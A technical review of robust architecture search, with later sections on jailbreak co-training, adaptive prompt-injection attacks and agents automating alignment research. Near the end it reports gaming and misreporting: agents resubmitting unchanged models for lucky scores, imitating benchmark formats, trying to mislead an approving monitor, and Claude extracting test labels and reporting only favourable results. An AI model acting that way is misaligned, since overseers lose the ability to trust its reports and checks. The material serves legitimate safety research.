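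Moving weights towards the input also increases computation, which makes this advice harder to interpret. On a 32 × 32 image, a convolution in the first stage runs at 1,024 positions, but by the last stage the image has shrunk to 8 × 8 and a convolution runs at only 64, so each weight in the first stage takes part in 16 times as many operations. The network that Huang, Wang and colleagues recommended, WRN-34-R, scored 53.2% under AutoAttack in the comparison by Wang, Sapkota and colleagues, against 52.0% for a WideResNet-34-12 with almost the same number of weights. But WRN-34-R needed twice as much computation, just as ARNAS needed about twice as much as AdvRush. Ou and colleagues suggest that ignoring computation may explain why some studies found that more weights help robustness while others found that they harm it.

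Better design can still help when computation is limited. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) derived rules for the block, depth and width of residual networks from a sample of architectures, which Wang and colleagues put at more than 1,000. One of the resulting networks scored 2.3 points higher than WRN-34-R under AutoAttack, with just over half the weights and computation. A smaller one beat an enlarged AdvRush network by 1.5 points with about the same computation and 40% fewer weights. In that comparison, a network built from rules that people derived did better than one from a differentiable search.

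## How much architecture search adds to adversarial training

An architecture that is unusually robust after ordinary training can be a poor choice for adversarial training, and the reverse can also be true. Papers on robust architectures often treat these two properties as one, partly because attacking networks already trained on clean images takes far less compute than adversarially training every candidate. For anyone who plans to use adversarial training, only the results after adversarial training matter.

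### Robustness after ordinary training

Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues compared hand-designed and searched networks without any adversarial training in *On Adversarial Robustness*. With a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, they found:

| Network | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD, 10 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 93.5 | 52.4 | 24.3 |
| DenseNet-169 | 94.7 | 53.5 | 26.2 |
| DARTS | 97.0 | 58.5 | 7.1 |
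| PDARTS | 97.1 | 58.7 | 9.3 |
| NSGA-Net (evolutionary search) | 96.9 | 66.1 | 11.1 |
| Random cells from the DARTS space | 95.6 | – | 14.5 |

The searched networks did better under FGSM but much worse under PGD, the stronger attack. Random cells were about twice as robust as the cell DARTS found, although they varied a lot (a standard deviation of 4.7 points over four runs). Devaguptapu and colleagues concluded that the weakness comes from the search methods rather than the search space. Their ensemble of several small networks built from random cells reached 21.7% accuracy under PGD.

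A robust accuracy of 24% at 8/255 is suspiciously high for a network trained without adversarial examples, which suggests a weak attack. The attack may have applied its budget to pixel values after they were rescaled for the network, which on CIFAR-10 would cut the real budget to about a quarter. The networks were also trained with different recipes. The hand-designed networks and the ensemble all had clean accuracies below 95%, so their robustness may partly reflect less thorough training.

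The pattern is also less consistent on other datasets. On ImageNet, Devaguptapu and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's top five guesses. EfficientNet-B4 was the most robust network under PGD, with 17.0% accuracy, compared with 10.5% for DenseNet-169. EfficientNets are enlarged versions of a searched network, so the claim that hand-designed networks are more robust on large datasets doesn't hold for them. Another problem with the ImageNet tests is that a ResNet-18 kept 21.7% accuracy under AutoPGD with ten restarts but only 2.4% under ordinary PGD, although AutoPGD should be at least as strong. AutoPGD may have stopped as soon as the top guess was wrong, with the right class still in the top five.

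In the same experiments, extra parameters seemed to stop helping beyond 20 to 25 million. The evidence for that limit comes only from the EfficientNets, whose PGD accuracy fell from 17.0% to 9.4% between B4 and B5. The larger versions were designed for larger images, but the test used the same image size for every version, and clean accuracy fell too.

In 2023, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper attacked networks built from each of the 6,466 distinct cells in the NAS-Bench-201 space, again after ordinary training, and published the results as a lookup table for robust architecture search. All the networks had the same layout outside the cell, which removes many of the differences that complicate the earlier comparison. The table doesn't show whether the best cells would also be the best after adversarial training.

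### Adversarially training every cell

Wu and colleagues answered that question by adversarially training the same 6,466 cells. Their benchmark, NAS-RobBench-201, covers CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-16-120, which contains images from 120 ImageNet classes shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels. They trained each cell with three random seeds on each dataset, or about 58,000 networks in total. Each network trained for 50 passes through the data against seven-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. Training all the cells with one seed on one dataset took about 34 hours on 350 GPUs. The whole benchmark took about 107,000 GPU-hours, or 1.8 per network.

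They then measured how similarly different tests rank the cells, using *Spearman's rank correlation*. It is 1 if two tests put the cells in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The table shows how well each measurement on CIFAR-10 predicts a cell's rank under PGD after adversarial training:

| Measurement | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy after adversarial training | 0.985 |
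| Clean accuracy after ordinary training | 0.970 |
| FGSM accuracy after ordinary training | 0.937 |
| PGD accuracy after ordinary training | 0.382 |

The first correlation means that a search could skip the attack when it scores a candidate. This saves little compute, because training each candidate takes much more than testing it. The second correlation is more useful, because it means that a search could rank candidates by clean accuracy after ordinary training. Seven-step PGD adds seven gradient computations to every weight update, so leaving it out would reduce the training compute to roughly an eighth. The table of clean accuracies for this search space has existed since 2020.

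The last correlation means that attacking ordinarily trained networks with PGD is a poor way to choose one for adversarial training. In *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, Feng, Ou and colleagues (2025) suggest that this is because strong attacks can reduce the accuracy of such networks to nearly zero, where it carries little information. If two networks score 0.3% and 0.1% on 10,000 images, their ranking depends on only 20 images. FGSM is a weaker attack and reduces accuracy less, which would explain why it predicts better.

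Suppose a search draws 150 random cells and picks the one with the best score, and that scores and robust accuracies are normally distributed. By a rough calculation, the chosen cell would typically be in the top 0.5% for robustness with a rank correlation of 0.970, but only in about the top 15% with 0.382.

The cells' accuracy ranges from about 40% to 70% under FGSM with a budget of 3/255. As with the supernet rankings in ordinary training, a high correlation over a wide range can hide disagreement among the best cells. Wu and colleagues note that clean and robust rankings agree well for weak cells but differ more among the best ones.

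### Search compared with random choice

Wu and colleagues ran three search methods 100 times each on CIFAR-10. Each run could look up 150 cells, about 2% of the space. The table shows the chosen cells' average accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 for each type of accuracy used to guide the search. The most robust cell in the benchmark scores 48.2%.

| Search method | Guided by clean accuracy (%) | Guided by PGD accuracy (%) |
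|---|---|---|
| Local search | 47.8 | 48.1 |
| Regularized evolution | 47.6 | 47.8 |
| Random search | 47.0 | 47.1 |

Local search beat random search by 1.0 point and came within 0.1 points of the best cell. Guiding the search by PGD accuracy instead of clean accuracy added only 0.3 points to local search and 0.1 to random search. Both versions looked up networks that were already adversarially trained, so the comparison doesn't directly test a search that uses ordinary training throughout.

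Without the table, even random search would take about 280 GPU-hours, because it has to train and score 150 cells. A single randomly chosen cell would do worse on average, and how much worse depends on how many weak cells the space contains.

The structure of the space helps explain why local search does so well. Each cell has 24 neighbours, so 150 lookups allow about six rounds of testing every neighbour, enough to change each of the six edges once. If each edge has one operation that works best regardless of the operations on the other edges, local search will reach the best cell this way. The ten most robust cells fit that description fairly well, since they mostly use the same operation on each edge. Most of their edges carry a 3 × 3 convolution, and one usually carries a skip connection.

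A 3 × 3 convolution has more weights than any other option in this search space. The search result may therefore mostly reflect that bigger cells are more robust, and someone who put 3 × 3 convolutions on nearly every edge would probably get close to the best result without searching. The number of edges matters less until few remain. The best cell with one edge removed scores 0.3 points lower under PGD than the best cell with all six. The gap is 1.2 points with two edges removed, 3.8 with three and 16.4 with four.

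Methods based on DARTS did far worse in this space. DARTS chose a cell with 21.3% accuracy under PGD, and AdvRush, which adds a robustness penalty to DARTS, chose one with 33.0%. Even in ordinary training, DARTS tends to choose cells full of skip connections in this space, so these results probably reflect that weakness more than the effect of the penalty. In the larger space its developers designed it for, AdvRush does at least as well as an ordinary search.

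The ranking of cells was similar on all three datasets, which suggests that an architecture found on a small dataset could be used on another, though all three have tiny images. Ou and colleagues claim that their searched network overturns the view that such architectures transfer poorly to complex tasks, but the network's low PGD accuracy on Tiny ImageNet doesn't support this.

Wu and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on 15 kinds of image corruption at the highest severity. The networks' ranking under PGD attack had a correlation above 0.9 with their ranking under 14 of the corruptions. For the other, reduced contrast, the correlation was −0.57, so a cell chosen for adversarial robustness can be a poor choice for low-contrast images.

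### A theory based on kernels

Wu and colleagues also proved a bound on the errors of adversarially trained networks, which depends on the architecture and could in principle score candidates without training them. It uses the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK), which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another:

$$k(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)^\top \, \nabla_\theta f(x')$$

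The gradients are taken at the initial weights, in the limit of an infinitely wide network. Let $K$ be the matrix of kernel values for all pairs of $N$ training inputs, and $y$ their labels, each +1 or −1. For a network with $L$ layers, the expected error is at most on the order of

$$L\sqrt{\frac{y^\top K^{-1} y}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability $1 - \delta$, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

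An example with two training inputs shows what the first term measures. Suppose each has a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.9 with the other, so the network treats them as similar. Then $y^\top K^{-1} y$ is about 1.05 if they have the same label and 20 if their labels differ, which makes the bound on the error more than four times as large. An architecture has a better guarantee if it treats inputs from different classes as different.

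The new part concerns training on a mixture of clean images, with weight $1 - \beta$, and attacked images, with weight $\beta$. For clean error, the kernel becomes

$$K_{\text{all}} = (1-\beta)^2 K + \beta(1-\beta)\big(\bar{K} + \bar{K}^\top\big) + \beta^2 \hat{K}$$

where $\bar{K}$ compares clean images with attacked ones and $\hat{K}$ compares attacked images with each other. With pure adversarial training, $\beta = 1$ and only $\hat{K}$ remains. The bound on robust error has the same form, but every image in it receives one more attack. With $\beta = 1$ it depends on images attacked twice, where the second attack starts from the result of the first and can leave the original budget.

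The proof's assumptions are far from practice. Input vectors have length 1, there are two classes, the attacker always finds the worst perturbation, and the network is so wide that its weights barely move during training, whereas real networks change their internal features substantially as they learn. The proof covers the choice of activation functions, skip connections and filter sizes in simple residual networks, not the cells in the benchmark.

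Turning the theorem into a usable score loses more. The bound shrinks as the kernel matrix's smallest eigenvalue grows, but Wu and colleagues estimate that eigenvalue by the matrix's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The matrix in the two-input example has a smallest eigenvalue of 0.1 and a norm of 1.90. If the kernel value between the two inputs were 0, the smallest eigenvalue would rise to 1 but the norm would fall to 1.41. The norm can therefore rank two architectures in the wrong order.

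Scores computed on attacked images did correlate better with accuracy after adversarial training than scores computed on clean images, as the theory predicts. KNAS, an existing search method that Wu and colleagues ran with attacked images in the kernel, chose cells with 47.2% accuracy under PGD. That is not meaningfully better than random search, but KNAS trained no networks, while random search had to adversarially train 150.

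### Later tests and larger search spaces

Several later methods also score candidates without training them. *TRNAS* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared some of them on NAS-RobBench-201. Its own method found a cell with 48.1% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, which the paper lists as the best in the benchmark. The original benchmark paper gives 48.2%, and Yang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to random seeds. Feng and colleagues' score led to a cell with 47.0%, and CRoZe led to one with 42.7%. The CRoZe figure may be a misprint, because its results under the other three attacks are about as good as those of cells that scored around 47%.

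The newest method matches local search without training any candidates, while the others do no better than random search. *TRNAS* notes that its score favors convolutions over pooling, which increases the number of weights. This preference is enough to do well in a search space where the best cells are nearly all convolutions.

Results from the small space don't establish how much search helps in larger ones. Local search can test a substantial part of a space with 6,466 cells, but not of one with $10^{18}$. The benchmark also fixes the number of cells and channels, but most of the gain from ARNAS, the search by Ou and colleagues, came from changing the channels. In a space where every candidate is reasonably good, clean accuracy may also predict robustness less well than it does here.

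Feng and colleagues searched the larger DARTS space by scoring 1,000 random architectures and training only the best. The score has the form

$$R = -\exp(\bar{k}\,t)\; S$$

where $\bar{k}$ is an average value of the kernel on clean images, $t$ stands for training time, and $S$ is AdvRush's measure of curvature, computed at the initial weights. The original bound on adversarial loss contains the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel on attacked images, with a minus sign. To avoid generating attacks, Feng and colleagues replaced it with the clean kernel and reversed the sign, arguing that clean and robust accuracy compete. That is hard to reconcile with NAS-RobBench-201, where the two rank cells almost identically.

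The search took 0.017 GPU-days, and after adversarial training the network reached 50.0% under AutoAttack. PDARTS, which searches only for clean accuracy, reached 48.5% with the same kind of training, and DARTS reached 46.8%. *TRNAS* reports a similar gain with better statistics, from 20 repeated searches. Its networks averaged 52.96% under 20-step PGD, with a standard deviation of 0.38 points, compared with 51.3% for PDARTS in the tests by Feng and colleagues. Searching for robustness instead of clean accuracy seems to add about 1.5 points in the DARTS space, more than the 0.3 points in the smaller one.

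The lead over hand-designed networks is harder to judge. Feng and colleagues list a ResNet-18 with 43.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost 7 points below their network. But this ResNet-18 performs only 38 million operations per image, compared with 556 million for the searched network. Such a low count is consistent with the ImageNet version of ResNet-18, which shrinks a 32 × 32 image to 8 × 8 before the first block. Pang and colleagues reached 48.5% under AutoAttack with a ResNet-18 and well-chosen training settings, which would reduce the lead to 1.5 points. Several papers on robust search, including one by Ou and colleagues, use the same 43.2% baseline.

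This correction also affects the comparison between ordinary and adversarial training. In tests by Devaguptapu and colleagues, ResNet-18 led PDARTS by 15 points under PGD after ordinary training. After adversarial training, PDARTS was either 5 points ahead or level, depending on which ResNet-18 result one uses.

Benchmarks for the DARTS space are still small. Feng and colleagues adversarially trained a random sample of its networks (223, according to *TRNAS*) and published their robust accuracies. *TRNAS* plots some of these accuracies, which range from about 38% to 43%. The differences between architectures in this space therefore appear modest, as they are after ordinary training.

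### Compared with size and data

Other changes to adversarial training have produced larger gains on CIFAR-10:

| Change | Gain in robust accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| PGD accuracy instead of clean accuracy as the guide for local search, small space | 0.3 (PGD) |
| Local search instead of random search, small space | 1.0 (PGD) |
| Robust search instead of PDARTS, DARTS space | 1.5 (AutoAttack) |
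| WideResNet-70-16 instead of WideResNet-28-10 | 3.1 to 3.5 (AutoAttack) |
| Additional photographs or generated images | 7 to 9 (AutoAttack) |

The rows come from different experiments, so only the rough sizes of the gains are comparable. The larger WideResNet has about seven times as many weights and needs correspondingly more compute each time it runs, whereas a better cell of the same size keeps its advantage without extra compute. The gains might also add up, but most searched networks have only a few million weights and were trained without additional data. A RobNet enlarged to the size of a WideResNet beat it in one study and lost to it in another.

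Hand-designed networks dominate the RobustBench leaderboard. Bunzel matched 184 of the leaderboard's 186 robust models to a standard architecture, such as a WideResNet, ResNet or ConvNeXt, or to a close variant of one. This doesn't prove that searched networks would do worse at that scale, since few teams may have tried them.

There appears to be no counterpart to NAS-RobBench-201 for transformers, and Wu and colleagues list the absence of transformers as a limitation. The choice between families of networks can matter more than the choice of cell, but a search confined to one kind of convolutional cell can't compare families. In Yan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments with SGD, even the least robust convolutional network was about 7 points ahead of the more robust of the two vision transformers. Transformers usually need more data than CIFAR-10 provides, so this gap may not hold on larger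 datasets.

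## Language models as attackers and as designers of robust training

Most learned attackers and controllers are small networks that help train image classifiers. A language model can also write the attacks that another model trains against, and a language model that can run code can propose and test complete training methods.

### Adversarial training with text

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but carefully written prompts, known as *jailbreaks*, can still make them comply. In *co-training*, one model (the attacker) learns to write such prompts while another (the defender) learns to resist them. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) present a co-training method called AdvGRPO in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. Its objective resembles the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues:

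$$\min_{\theta_D} \Big( \max_{\theta_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful } q}\big[J_{\text{harm}}(r, q)\big] \; - \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless } q}\big[J_{\text{help}}(r, q)\big] \Big)$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_D$ are the weights of the attacker and the defender, $q$ is a request and $r$ is the defender's reply. A third language model, the *judge*, assigns both scores, which run from 0 to 1. $J_{\text{harm}}$ measures how fully a reply complies with a harmful request, and $J_{\text{help}}$ measures how well it answers a harmless one. The second term has the same role as the clean loss in TRADES. Without it, the defender could get a perfect score by refusing every request.

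A change within an image attack's budget doesn't alter the correct answer, but an attacker that writes prompts can change every word, so the judge has to check that the reply still serves the original harmful request. PGD also has no gradient to follow from the judge's score back to the words of a prompt.

AdvGRPO therefore uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of REINFORCE. The attacker and defender repeat the exchange several times for each request, and the update compares each reward $R_i$ with the others in its group:

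$$a_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. Suppose the defender replies to four attacks on the same request, resists one and gives in to the other three, for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The first reply gets $a = 1.73$ and the others get −0.58, so training makes the words of the first reply more likely and those of the others less likely. If all four rewards are equal, the defender learns nothing from the group. A very weak attacker is thus nearly useless for training, because every reply earns about the same reward.

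The attacker also gets a reward for the prompt itself, which the judge scores for coherence and for sticking to the request. This lets the attacker learn even while its attacks fail. AdvGRPO normalizes each kind of reward separately before adding them. If success varied between 0 and 1 within a group but prompt quality only between 0.5 and 0.6, success would dominate a plain sum. After separate normalization, the two count equally unless the developers weight them differently.

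Unlike a correct label, a judge can be wrong, and the attacker and defender can both learn to exploit its mistakes. Bullwinkel and colleagues added fixed rules against two such tricks. The defender gets no reward if more than 30% of the letters in its answer to an English request are in a non-Latin script, which could otherwise confuse the judge. The attacker gets no reward if its prompt's formatting suggests that it answered the harmful request itself instead of getting the defender to do so.

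Training goes as follows:

1. Train the attacker alone against a fixed model, in this case OpenAI's GPT-4.1.
2. Freeze the defender and train the attacker for ten steps.
3. Freeze the attacker and train the defender for ten steps on a mixture of attacked harmful requests and ordinary harmless ones.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rewards settle, which took about 500 steps in one run.

Step 1 is included because resisting weak attacks is easier than discovering strong ones. When both models started from scratch, the defender soon dominated. Using a model without safety training as the attacker doesn't solve this problem, because such models attacked poorly until they had practised.

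### How robust and how useful the defenders are

Bullwinkel and colleagues compare AdvGRPO with two co-training methods from 2025. In Self-RedTeam, a single model plays both attacker and defender. AdvGame trains two separate models on pairs of outputs, raising the probability of the better output in each pair. All three methods started from the same defender, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The first four columns give the percentage of attacks that succeeded on four fixed sets of prompts, where lower is better. The last two give the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the defender answered.

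| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless, WildJailbreak | Harmless, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before co-training | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 23.7 | 99.2 | 95.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.6 | 22.0 | 98.4 | 82.8 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 1.2 | 94.4 | 81.2 |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 2.0 | 95.6 | 95.6 |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 1.7 | 88.8 | 93.6 |

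Co-training clearly helps. AdvGRPO also had almost no effect on general knowledge, as scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, went from 73.5% to 73.3% or 73.4%. But AdvGame resisted more attacks on all four sets when the attackers were the same size. AdvGRPO matched it on HarmBench only with an attacker twice as large.

AdvGRPO's advantage over AdvGame is usefulness, but this depends on the test. It answered 12 to 14 percentage points more of the harmless requests in XSTest. On WildJailbreak, AdvGame was safer and answered more harmless requests than the AdvGRPO defender trained against the larger attacker. That defender also answered fewer harmless requests than the one trained against the smaller attacker, so it may be safer partly because it refuses more. The figures for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame come from the AdvGame paper rather than from new tests, so the test procedures may have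 differed.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested which parts of the method matter by removing them one at a time and training each version with three random seeds. Without the attacker's initial training, the attack success rate rose from 4.9% to 7.1% on HarmBench and from 21.8% to 32.1% on WildJailbreak. Without separate normalization of the rewards, it rose from 21.8% to 30.4% on WildJailbreak. Both WildJailbreak increases are only about one standard error, because the results varied widely between seeds (the standard deviation was 15 to 17 points for the reduced versions). The HarmBench increase from removing initial training is about two standard errors.

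The AdvGame paper reported that GRPO was unstable in co-training. GRPO stayed stable in all of these experiments, even when one of AdvGRPO's three parts was removed, so no single part explains why AdvGRPO avoids this instability.

### Attacks that become alike

Unlike PGD, which attacks each image separately, a trained attacker maximizes its average reward over many requests, and one reliable strategy can be enough to do that. In AdvGRPO, the attacker's prompts narrowed to a small set of approaches during training. The defender then trains mostly against those approaches, much as networks trained on FGSM learn to resist only the perturbations FGSM produces. This may be why AdvGRPO did relatively badly on DAN, whose jailbreaks differ from the ones it trained on.

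Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies that keep the attacker's wording varied. One increased diversity slightly but was hard to tune. The other kept the wording varied but didn't change the dominant strategy, because one strategy can be phrased in many ways. They suggest rewarding strategies that differ from earlier ones, or adding jailbreaks from other sources to the defender's training.

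The four safety tests are also a weak check because their prompts were written in advance, like stored adversarial images made for other networks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes adaptive attacks on 12 well-known defences against jailbreaks and *prompt injection*, which hides instructions in the material a model processes. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the defences' original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. A stronger test of AdvGRPO would freeze the finished defender and train a new attacker against it, which the method's first training step already makes possible.

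### Agents as search controllers

An *agent* is a language model that uses tools and acts on the results over many steps. It can serve as a search controller by proposing a training method, running it, reading the score and revising the method. Unlike Zoph and Le's controller, which chose from a fixed set of options and learned by updating its weights, an agent can write an entire training program, and its weights don't change during the search. It records what it learns in notes, which it reads before the next attempt, so in this respect the process is closer to evolutionary search.

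Two studies from early 2026 used agents in this way. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that fine-tunes language models to remove safety failures, and reported lower failure rates than with non-adaptive methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and reported that the agents did better than human researchers.

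The broadest test so far is by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. A version on the blog of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has the bolder title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten failures separately. For each one, the final check used a benchmark that the agents never saw:

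| Failure | Behaviour to remove | Unseen test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | Repeated pushback in conversation |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | Another family of jailbreaks |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | Tool use by an agent |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful actions for needless advantage | New text games |
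| Deception | Stating what the model "knows" to be false | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a source doesn't support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Letting a person's group shape the text | New scenes and occupations |
| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information improperly | Cases under another law |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the user's goal | Text adventures |
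| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Science questions |

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. One attempt went as follows:

1. Read a shared survey of the literature, the other agents' results and a leaderboard.
2. Write the training code and a short description of the method, before seeing any result.
3. Submit both to a monitor, which rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy the outputs of a stronger model.
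4. Train the target model, which has 2 to 7 billion parameters, for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. Send the trained model to a separate evaluator, which returns only scores, and post the result for the other agents.

The score measures how much of the gap to a perfect result the method closes. If a benchmark's score starts at $s_0$ and rises to $s$, the share closed is

$$c = \frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}$$

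A rise from 0.5 to 0.8 closes 60% of the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of $c$ over three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero, whereas its ordinary average would be 53%. This discourages agents from specializing in the easiest benchmark. When Chen and colleagues had agents work on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize.

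According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard also improved the result on the unseen benchmark. Chen and colleagues then chose a method for each failure and tested it with Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained model on almost every failure. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

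The methods probably made the models somewhat worse at following instructions, although Anthropic's summary says that they worked without degrading capabilities. Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, including those for jailbreaks and prompt injection. These methods passed the capability check because it detects only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. No single drop is statistically clear, but it is unlikely that all ten scores fell by chance.

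Most of the methods were variations on published ones. For sycophancy, 98% of them trained the target model on its own non-sycophantic answers. As in architecture search, the agents did well partly because their search space already contained good options.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety and had each published on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to write down a method, which the study's team then implemented. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average.

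The agents made about 150 attempts at each failure, while the human researchers could not revise their methods after seeing results, so Chen and colleagues say that this isn't a direct comparison. They add that the agents' figure is too high because it is the best of many noisy scores. Being unable to revise was a particular disadvantage because the score is a geometric mean, so a good idea scores zero if one benchmark doesn't improve. An agent that got a zero could find the weak benchmark and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea passed the capability check with a score above zero.

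The deception results show how much the choice of comparison matters. Anthropic reports that the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while six human proposals closed an average of 20%. But it puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of the best human proposal. Both were based on training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as without it.

The advantage therefore seems to come mostly from repeated testing. Chen and colleagues ran 30 more searches that each started from a human idea, and these searches did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. A fairer test would let researchers revise their methods, or use 150 attempts to tune the best human idea with ordinary hyperparameter search. The agents might still have the advantage on cost, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a researcher.

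It is less clear which parts of the system helped. For sycophancy, removing the agents' access to one another's results lowered the share of the gap closed from 23.3% to 17.1%, and removing the literature survey lowered it from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, and the two results for the complete system differ by 6.1 percentage points, about as much as the 6.2-point drop from removing access to other agents' results.

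### Why fixing a failure is not the same as robustness

A benchmark measures how often a model fails on a fixed collection of prompts, but adversarial robustness depends on the worst input an attacker can find. Suppose a model resists 95% of a benchmark's jailbreaks. If an attacker tries 20 different prompts for the same request, each with an independent 5% chance of success, at least one will work 64% of the time. An attacker who learns from each refusal would succeed more often.

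The jailbreak benchmarks in the study include stored attacks generated by other researchers. The agents' methods had to resist three kinds of attack, which is harder than resisting one, but the stored prompts stay the same as training changes the model. Petri comes closer to an adaptive attack because it writes new scenarios and can continue the conversation, though it doesn't train an attacker against the model. The results for jailbreaks and prompt injection are therefore good evidence of fewer failures on typical attacks, but weak evidence of robustness to a determined attacker. For failures such as hallucination, which usually nobody is trying to cause, an average over realistic prompts is closer to what users care about.

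### Can agents test image defences?

If agents are to design robust training methods, they or someone else must be able to break the bad ones. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents can break defences for image classifiers. The agent receives a defence's code, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, and has to produce adversarial examples. An attack succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half of clean accuracy. A program can check this, so the evaluation doesn't have to rely on the agent's own claim of success.

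Of the benchmark's 75 defences, 24 are exercises from a course on evaluating robustness, rewritten to be easy to analyse, and 51 come from researchers' own code. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the exercises (75%) but only 6 of the real defences, which the paper gives as 13% (a figure caption gives 9 of 51). The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke fewer exercises (13) but more real defences (11), so success on the exercises was a poor guide to success on real code.

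The agent worked in four stages, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost some defences at each one:

| Stage | Real defences completed (of 51) |
|---|---|
| Run the model correctly | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Attack it with FGSM | 13 |
| Attack it with PGD | 11 |

Many failures were ordinary software problems. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have. Some failures involved the central difficulty in testing defences, which is that a defence can mask its gradients so that PGD moves in useless directions. The agents never found the right fix when this happened.

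Scores had improved by July 2025. In the final version of the paper, Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences, and that a combination of agents broke 87% and 37%. Newer models appear to have no published scores. Opus 4 is several versions behind the Opus 4.8 that Chen and colleagues used, so current agents would probably do better.

Even a perfect agent might not reach 100%, because some defences work. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept more than half of its clean accuracy under PGD, so PGD would count as a failed attack here. When an agent fails to break a defence, the defence may be robust, the code may have been too awkward to work with, or the attack may have been poor.

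A successful attack is unambiguous, though, so agents can still be a useful addition to AutoAttack. Carlini and colleagues' agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. Panfilov, Romov and colleagues report in *Claudini* that agents have since discovered stronger attack algorithms against language models than the published ones, which adds to the case for including agents in tests of new defences.

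### When agents exploit the score

Any search for high scores can find ways to raise them without improving the model. An agent can also understand how the test works and plan around it. Anthropic reports that it recently learned Claude can cheat by extracting test labels from a remote server and by reporting only favourable results.

Chen and colleagues checked for cheating by having a monitor read the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning. They confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%, some of which involved more than one kind:

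- In 26 attempts, the agent submitted an unchanged model again in the hope of a luckier score.
- In 10, it made training data that imitated the format of a benchmark.
- In 8, it tried to mislead the monitor that approves methods.

None of these became a reported method. Only one reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it did so by repeating a method that already worked and getting a lucky result.

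Held-out tests deal well with some of these problems. A fresh test removes the advantage of a lucky score, and an unseen benchmark exposes a model that has learned only the format of the known ones. Chen and colleagues also kept the unseen data under a separate user account that the agents' programs couldn't read.

These precautions don't protect against blind spots that the agents, the monitors and the Petri judge may share, since all of them were Claude models. The monitor caught cheating in 2.4% of attempts, but the true share may be higher. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor found most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to mention its intentions in its reasoning, but warns that future models might not. The experiment with the most practical importance also had the weakest separation between search and test. In it, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8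 and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model, but the search maximized the score from the same Petri audit that produced these figures.

Human review has limits. The agents produced too many methods for people to rerun, so each came with a written description. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on tasks whose results are hard to check, agents could produce convincing research with systematic errors that both they and human reviewers miss, even without sabotage. Chen and colleagues consider their task safer to automate because they use benchmarks chosen in advance to determine whether a method works.

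A benchmark can show that a defence against adversarial examples fails, but not that it would withstand every attack. Agents can also produce candidate defences much faster than experts can study them. Automated attacks could eliminate most candidates, leaving people to design adaptive attacks for the few that remain. Those few would need close attention, because a search that rewards surviving the automated attacks also favours defences whose weaknesses those attacks happen to miss.
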